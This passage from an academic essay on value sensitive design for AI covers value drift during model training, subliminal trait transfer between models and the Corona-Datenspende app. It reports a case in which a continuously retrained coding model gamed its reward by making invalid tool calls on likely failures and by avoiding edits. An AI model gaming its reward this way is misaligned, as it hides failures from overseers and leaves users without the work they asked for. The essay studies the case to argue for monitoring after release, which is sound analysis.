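To calculate the ratio, the office has to know which group each taxpayer belongs to, which is information the designers kept out of the detector. It would have to hold that data separately for monitoring, which creates some tension with the privacy norm. Somebody also has to choose 1.25 instead of 1.1 or 2, and so decide how much inequality to tolerate.

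### Where a language model's values can shift

The detector learns from its own results, but most language models don't, because their weights usually stay fixed between releases. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, says most other providers release a new model only every few months. A chatbot therefore doesn't normally lose a value because of what its users said last week. Its behaviour can still change during training, with a new version, or in response to the text it receives.

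In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how the values that models express shift during training. They saved copies of four open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families as training went on, and asked the copies 550 value-laden questions on 11 topics. Another model classified each answer as supportive, opposed or neutral on the topic. When they trained the smallest Llama model on real conversations between people and a chatbot, the average probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. When they trained the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and responses, that probability hardly changed, but the probability of a supportive answer rose by 15 points. Alpaca was meant to teach models to follow instructions, so this shift is a fair example of an emergent effect.

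In the next stage, developers usually train a model on choices between better and worse answers. Bhatia and colleagues found that this rarely changed the stances much, because the preferred and rejected answers tended to express similar values. This may understate the effect, since one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. A stance on immigration is closer to an opinion than to a value in Friedman's sense, but a developer who wanted a neutral chatbot would still care about shifts of this size.

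Each new version repeats the risk, and some companies release new versions very quickly. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor retrains its coding model on users' reactions and ships an improved version as often as every five hours, after checking it against a set of tests. This is the closest real counterpart to the tax detector, and it went wrong in two ways. The training process discarded any example in which the model made an invalid call to a software tool, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty for failing. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written.

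The engineers began to count broken calls as failures. They noticed the second problem when monitoring showed that the model was making fewer and fewer edits, and they changed the reward. The case supports Umbrello and Van de Poel's view that monitoring a system after release is useful. It is a favourable case, though, because edits are easy to count and the company had a commercial reason to count them, whereas fairness to people who aren't customers is hard to measure and a company has no such reason to measure it.

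### Subliminal learning

Developers often train one model, the student, on text produced by another, the teacher. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a trait that the text never mentions, and they called this subliminal learning. Umbrello uses their work in his 2026 editorial on the insufficiency critique, giving the example of a teacher that prefers owls and produces only sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers comes to prefer owls too, and filtering out owl-related content does not prevent this.

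Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely followed the same procedure. They instructed a teacher to love a particular animal and asked it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discarded any output containing anything besides numbers and separators, and kept 10,000 examples. They then trained a student on these without showing it the instruction, and asked it 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" 100 times each. A Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and 50.4% afterwards, at the best setting with its usual instructions.

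LoRA is a training method that saves computation by leaving a model's original weights alone and training a small addition to them. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest when the addition was of medium size and disappeared when they trained all the weights, so they call it an artefact of the method. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) contradict that conclusion in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, where they trained all the weights of a much smaller model and found that traits still passed across. The effect therefore doesn't always depend on LoRA, though it seems fragile in the larger models.

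Tang and colleagues also varied how closely the teacher and student were related. They compared each student with control students that had learned from a model without the preference. The table shows the share of students with a stronger preference than every control, and how much the preference typically rose among those students. Pythia and OLMo are families of open models.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
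|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Cloud and colleagues had found no transfer between models with different starting weights. These figures show that it can happen, but the risk is much greater when the teacher and student are copies of the same model.

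Although a favourite animal is harmless and hardly a value, the experiment is a good example of a change that is both emergent and opaque, since nobody reading the numbers would see any sign of wolves in them. Umbrello concludes that better filtering for meaning can't block such transmission. That seems right, but developers can filter for other things. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often each number came first in the teacher's sequences. In the Pythia models, 40% to 92% of the effect survived, and in the OLMo models, 5% to 36% did. So at least part of the signal is a simple statistic that developers could look for.

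Developers can also test the student, if they know which traits to ask about. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student sometimes shifts more towards a related trait than towards the teacher's own. A developer who knew of the teacher's preference for emerald and asked the student only about emerald could miss a larger shift towards another colour.

Test results also depend on the instructions the model is given. Nief and colleagues trained a student model with an instruction that called it ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when tested with that instruction, but in only 0.9% when the instruction called it Qwen, although its weights were the same. A chatbot that saves notes about a user and adds them to later conversations could presumably shift in a similar way. Monitoring a language model therefore has to cover its instructions and saved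 notes, since a test under one set of instructions may reveal little about how the model behaves under another.

### Whether a machine can contain a value

Johnson and Verdicchio (2024) would object to most of this vocabulary. In *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values*, they argue that values are things people regard as important, so code can't contain them. People attribute values to an AI system because of its effects, which come from the code together with the people and organisations around it.

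In one of their examples, a social network's advertising system showed a gender-neutral advert for science and engineering jobs to fewer women than men. Showing the advert to women cost more because advertisers bid against one another to reach young women, who are a valuable audience. The system was designed to keep costs down, so anyone who searched its code for prejudice would have found none.

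They also criticise Van de Poel directly, using Israel's Iron Dome anti-missile system as an example. Its designers may have embedded the value of protecting Israeli lives, but Hamas could then find a tactic that gets missiles through, even though nobody has altered the code. On Van de Poel's definition, the system would not have disembodied the value, because it didn't adapt itself. Whether it would still embody the value depends on whether the new tactic counts as "normal circumstances", which could be argued either way.

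Life-cycle monitoring answers much of the practical side of the objection. A limit on unequal rates would have exposed the gap in the job adverts, whether the cause lay in the code or in the bidding. Umbrello and Van de Poel also say that testing must cover people's behaviour and the effects on society, as well as technical function. Kudina and Van de Poel (2024) want designers to consider the wider system that an AI joins. Van de Poel's own account includes people and institutions, so he can agree that fixing the problem with the adverts may require changing the auction's rules. On this reading, "embedding a value" is tolerable shorthand for giving a system properties that tend to support the value in a particular setting.

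Monitoring doesn't address the point about interpretation. A tax office that monitors the ratio of flagging rates has already decided what fairness means, and the people it inspects may interpret the same figures differently. Johnson and Verdicchio are right that retraining can't resolve such a disagreement. The office would have to involve those people in judging the results as well as in choosing the values at the start.

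### When the values change instead

In the tax example, the system changed while the office's idea of fairness stayed the same, but ideas of fairness can change too. Johnson and Verdicchio point out that people reinterpret social values over time, and give the example of universal suffrage, whose meaning has sometimes expanded. Suppose the detector keeps flagging 5% of each group, but the public comes to believe that anyone selected for inspection deserves to know why. The ratio would still be 1, so it would trigger no alarm, but the system would no longer meet people's expectations.

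Van de Poel treats this problem separately, as design for value change. Restoring an earlier version would not help, because it has the same fault. The office has to return to the phase of identifying values and ask people again. The same problem can arise with fixed weights, since a language model that behaves exactly as it did two years ago can stop matching its users' values. Repeated tests of the model would keep giving the same results, so its developer would learn this only by asking the users.

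## Turning values into requirements for particular systems

Umbrello and Van de Poel illustrate their process with Corona-Datenspende ("corona data donation"), an app that the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's federal agency for disease control, released on 7 April 2020. Users entered their age, sex, height, weight and postcode, and shared their pulse, sleep, activity and, on some devices, body temperature from a smartwatch or fitness band. An acute respiratory infection usually alters these readings, so the institute hoped to detect symptoms like fever and map likely infections by postcode.

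### The analysis of the app

Umbrello and Van de Poel begin with the context, which they describe as a tension between protecting public health and keeping the economy going. The system should promote health, one of the United Nations goals, and, like any AI system, respect the four values set out by the European expert group.

They then look for concerns specific to the setting, chiefly that voluntary use of the app might become compulsory in practice if employers or public transport operators required it. People might respond by switching off their phones to hide whom they had met, which would add to the health risks. Umbrello and Van de Poel also cite an open letter in which sixty Dutch scientists and other experts warned of stigma, discrimination and a false sense of security that could make people careless about keeping their distance.

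To show how a value becomes a requirement, they trace prevention of harm down the value hierarchy. At the middle level they place two of the AI4SG norms, privacy protection and situational fairness, and derive technical requirements from them. For privacy, they discuss pseudonyms, local data storage, and automatic deletion after a certain period. They stress that this is only one possible route, and that a designer could also use the fairness norm to specify explicability. Because of this freedom, two teams could both follow the method correctly and build quite different apps.

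Umbrello and Van de Poel acknowledge that they analyzed the app only after its release. They understand why the institute released it directly in a crisis, but suspect that doing so was unwise. They would have preferred a series of trials, starting with mock-ups and growing in size, much as researchers test a new drug. Engineers can deal with some privacy problems at their desks, but can't reliably predict how people will behave once they have the app.

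### Tracing contacts and donating data

Umbrello and Van de Poel mistakenly call Corona-Datenspende a contact-tracing app. The Robert Koch Institute (2020) wrote in the press release announcing the app, *Mit Daten von Fitnessarmbändern und Smartwatches mehr über die Verbreitung des Coronavirus*, that it was not for tracing contacts. The only location data the app asked for was the postcode.

The mistake matters because the process starts with an analysis of context, and some of the worries Umbrello and Van de Poel raise apply to a different technology. People can't hide their contacts by switching off their phones if the app doesn't record contacts. Employers would also have had little reason to demand this app, since the institute said it could not reliably diagnose an individual. Other worries do apply to this app. Umbrello and Van de Poel point out that someone could use data sorted by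 postcode to discriminate against a whole area, and that pseudonyms may not stop people from being identified.

Twelve days after the app's release, Tschirsich, Jäger and Zilch (2020) gave a more precise account of its risks in *Blackbox-Sicherheitsbetrachtung Corona-Datenspende-App des RKI*, a security analysis for the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. They found that for most brands of device, the institute's server fetched the data directly from the device maker or from Google Fit, bypassing the user's phone, and only then replaced the person's identity with a pseudonym. To fetch the data, the server kept access credentials that could also retrieve a donor's full fitness history and, with several providers, their name. An attacker who stole these credentials could therefore identify donors despite the pseudonyms.

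The table pairs these findings with the AI4SG norms to show what a more complete value hierarchy for the app might have contained. The pairings are only illustrative, because the reviewers did not use VSD. The last row is an added example.

| Norm | Weakness | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy protection | The server could obtain donors' names | The phone replaces the identity before it sends anything |
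| Data subject consent | Deleting the app did not automatically end the server's access | Deleting the app cancels the access |
| Safeguards against manipulation | An outsider could easily create false donors in any postcode | Each donor account depends on a real phone or SIM card |
| Situational fairness | Only people with a wearable device contribute | Officials check the map against other data before acting on it |

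The manipulation problem is the most interesting because the government hoped to use the results when deciding on local restrictions. Tschirsich and colleagues describe how someone could fake a cluster of infections to shut down a factory. Umbrello and Van de Poel have a norm for this risk, but they don't apply it to the app. The norms seem useful as a checklist, but a designer also needs a technical investigation to find out where the data goes and who can alter it. In this case, a short outside security review did that.

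The app also changed after its release. *Wearable data reveals distinct characteristics of individuals with persistent symptoms* (Ledebur, Wiedermann and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 500,000 people had registered by December 2022 and over 120,000 of them supplied more than 600 days of data. By then, participants were also answering regular surveys about tests, symptoms and well-being. Ledebur and colleagues used the data to study 50 people whose fatigue and shortness of breath persisted after an infection. At least three weeks before falling ill, they were already taking about 3,000 fewer steps a day than others of the same age and gender.

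This contributes to health, but not in the way the institute announced in 2020. The change supports Umbrello and Van de Poel's case for continuing the design process after release, because people who agreed to help map an outbreak may feel differently about a long-term study of their fitness.

### Care robots, health assistants and vehicles

In *Value Sensitive Design to Achieve the UN SDGs with AI*, Umbrello, Capasso and colleagues (2021) apply the same process to PHAROS 2.0, a robot that other researchers had built to guide older people through physical exercises at home. The robot demonstrates an exercise, uses neural networks to recognise and evaluate the person's movements, and reports to medical staff.

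Umbrello and colleagues start from the work of Aimee van Wynsberghe, who had already adapted VSD to care robots. She drew four values from care ethics: attentiveness to a person's needs, responsibility for meeting them, competence in doing so, and the person's ability to guide the care in return. Umbrello and colleagues think these values fit the relationship between a carer and a patient but leave out much of what surrounds an AI system, such as the company that supplies it and the health service that relies on it, so they add the values and norms from the 2021 framework.

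They translate respect for autonomy into requirements using the three norms on suiting interventions to the user, protecting privacy, and keeping the system's interpretations close to people's own. The features they connect with autonomy include a recommendation system that offers a set of exercises instead of one, and automatic recognition of the person the robot is dealing with, so that it can communicate with patients, carers and medical staff. The choice of exercises is a plausible example, but the recognition feature is less convincing because a robot that reports to medical staff could just as easily leave a patient with less control.

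The robot's developers had already proposed the new recommendation system without using this analysis, so the analysis only adds a reason for it. Umbrello and colleagues call the paper a conceptual investigation, and they built and tested nothing. This is a serious limitation, as one of their judgements shows. They suggest that at home, privacy and safety may deserve priority over human contact and trust, because the patient and the carers already trust each other. That may be true of someone with a devoted family, but an old person who lives alone might miss an exercise instructor's weekly visit far more than they value their privacy. Designers would have to ask such people to find out.

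Capasso and Umbrello reuse the framework in *Responsible nudging for social good* (2022), on digital health assistants that nudge their users, or steer their choices without forbidding anything. Here the European values, which were constraints in Umbrello and Van de Poel's version, provide the good to pursue, and the AI4SG norms set the limits. The care robot paper gives the European values both roles, describing them as minimum conditions in one place and as values to respect "as much as possible" in another.

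A designer needs to know which version to follow. If autonomy only has to be respected as far as possible, a large enough health benefit might justify an assistant that manipulates patients into exercising more, the kind of trade the original distinction rules out.

Umbrello has also worked on autonomous vehicles with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, focusing on the values of explainability and verifiability. A vehicle is explainable if people can understand why it braked, and verifiable if they can check that it will brake when it should.

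In *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, Cociancig and Heuer (2026) illustrate the difference by outlining a vehicle project of their own. They begin with a theory of meaningful human control, which Umbrello has also used in his work on autonomous weapons. The theory requires that the vehicle respond to the moral reasons that matter to people, and that its actions be traceable to a responsible human. Cociancig and Heuer use the first condition to derive alerts that explain the vehicle's decisions, and the second to derive a way for the driver to override it. They would show digital mock-ups to stakeholders and revise them in every phase.

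An engineer could implement these requirements, but an alert can clearly explain a decision that rests on bad reasons. Stakeholders can judge from a mock-up whether the explanation makes sense to them, but it takes testing or formal proof to show whether the vehicle will behave that way on the road. Cociancig and Heuer offer the project as a brief example of research design, so it has no results.

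### Evidence that the method works

Most of Umbrello's applications are analyses on paper. Cociancig and Heuer's main contribution is a systematic review of how other researchers have applied VSD to AI. They searched for studies published up to the end of 2024 and found 474 that mentioned VSD in the abstract, of which they kept 37. They excluded 155 because they included none of VSD's three investigations, and others because they altered the method or did not concern AI.

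Of the 37 studies, 34 included a conceptual investigation and 21 included all three kinds of investigation. Only one study reported revisiting any phase of the design, although Friedman's method depends on doing so. This count must be strict, since the review also describes a few studies that refined prototypes after feedback. Autonomy and privacy were the most common of Friedman's thirteen values, appearing in 17 and 15 studies, and no study addressed universal usability. Only one study mentioned generative AI.

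In 2023 Gerdes and Frandsen reviewed almost three decades of research on VSD for all kinds of technology and concluded that researchers often neglected the technical investigations. In their review, Cociancig and Heuer could not confirm this for AI, but they found that researchers seldom explain what they did in a technical investigation. Most of these investigations consist of translating values into requirements, usually without a set procedure and on the researchers' own judgement. Cociancig and Heuer call this a major blind spot and recommend checking each translation by comparing the design with existing systems or by showing mock-ups to designers.

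Value hierarchies are among the more structured approaches they found, which counts in favour of Umbrello's use of them. A hierarchy lets others see how values were translated into requirements and object if they disagree. But it does not make the translation correct, as the example of the hens' floor area showed.

The review covers how faithfully researchers followed VSD, but even perfect fidelity would not show that VSD leads to better systems. A test of that could give two teams the same brief, have only one use VSD, and ask outsiders to assess both products without knowing which team made which. Cociancig and Heuer report no such comparison. They also excluded altered versions of VSD, so their review is only an indirect guide to Umbrello and Van de Poel's version.

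Chen and Zhu's *Towards Value-Sensitive Learning Analytics Design* (2018) is one of the more complete attempts to apply VSD to a working system. They designed a recommendation system for WikiProjects, the groups of volunteers who look after particular subjects on Wikipedia. They studied the literature and the community's values, built prototypes, and tested and refined them with intended users. They conclude that VSD could be a viable way to balance many values in such a system.

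That is good evidence that a team can carry the process through to working software, which none of Umbrello's own examples provides. It is weaker evidence about the results, because volunteers might have been equally happy with a system from a team that simply consulted its users well. Chen and Zhu also concede that it is hard to match a wide range of values to the many options for designing an algorithm. Choosing among those options requires technical expertise that some stakeholders lack, so engineers may still make the most important decisions in a participatory project.

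More recent work has mostly widened the range of uses. *Personalised care, youth mental health, and digital technology* (2025) applies VSD to mental health services for young people. *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (2026) examines how AI might help or hinder people who pray, and cites Umbrello and Van de Poel on the need to monitor which values a system learns. Other work, such as *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values* (2026), aims to help designers weigh values against harms while a product is still an idea. Such tools could well improve the ideas, but a study of early concepts cannot test Umbrello and Van de Poel's proposal for monitoring a system after release.

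### What the method asks of engineers

Umbrello's proposals give engineers much of the work. In 2022 he argued that they should think of an AI system as part of the societies that use it, and that the Envisioning Cards could help them reconcile wider human values with the economic values that dominate most engineering workplaces. He has also proposed fitting VSD into agile development, in which a team builds software in short cycles and adjusts its plans after each one. This is sensible, because a team that works in cycles is less likely to skip the repetition that nearly all of the 37 studies left out. *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits* (2024) also says that one advantage of VSD is that developers can add it to the processes they already use.

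The difficulty with stakeholder research is the time it takes. Cociancig and Heuer report that it uses a lot of resources and that many of the studies relied on small and possibly biased samples. Those were academic projects, and a commercial team that has to deliver something every two weeks would probably find it even harder to recruit people who are affected by its product but don't use it. A company that releases new versions as often as Cursor could run an automatic check on each one but could not interview people that often.

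A team could deal with this by having software test the requirements it has agreed on, such as a limit on unequal treatment, in every cycle, which takes little effort. It could then save its interviews for when it has to choose or reconsider a requirement, for example when the product acquires a new purpose, as Corona-Datenspende did. Cociancig and Heuer would add that the researchers should first write down their own values about the technology, because those values influence which requirements they think of.
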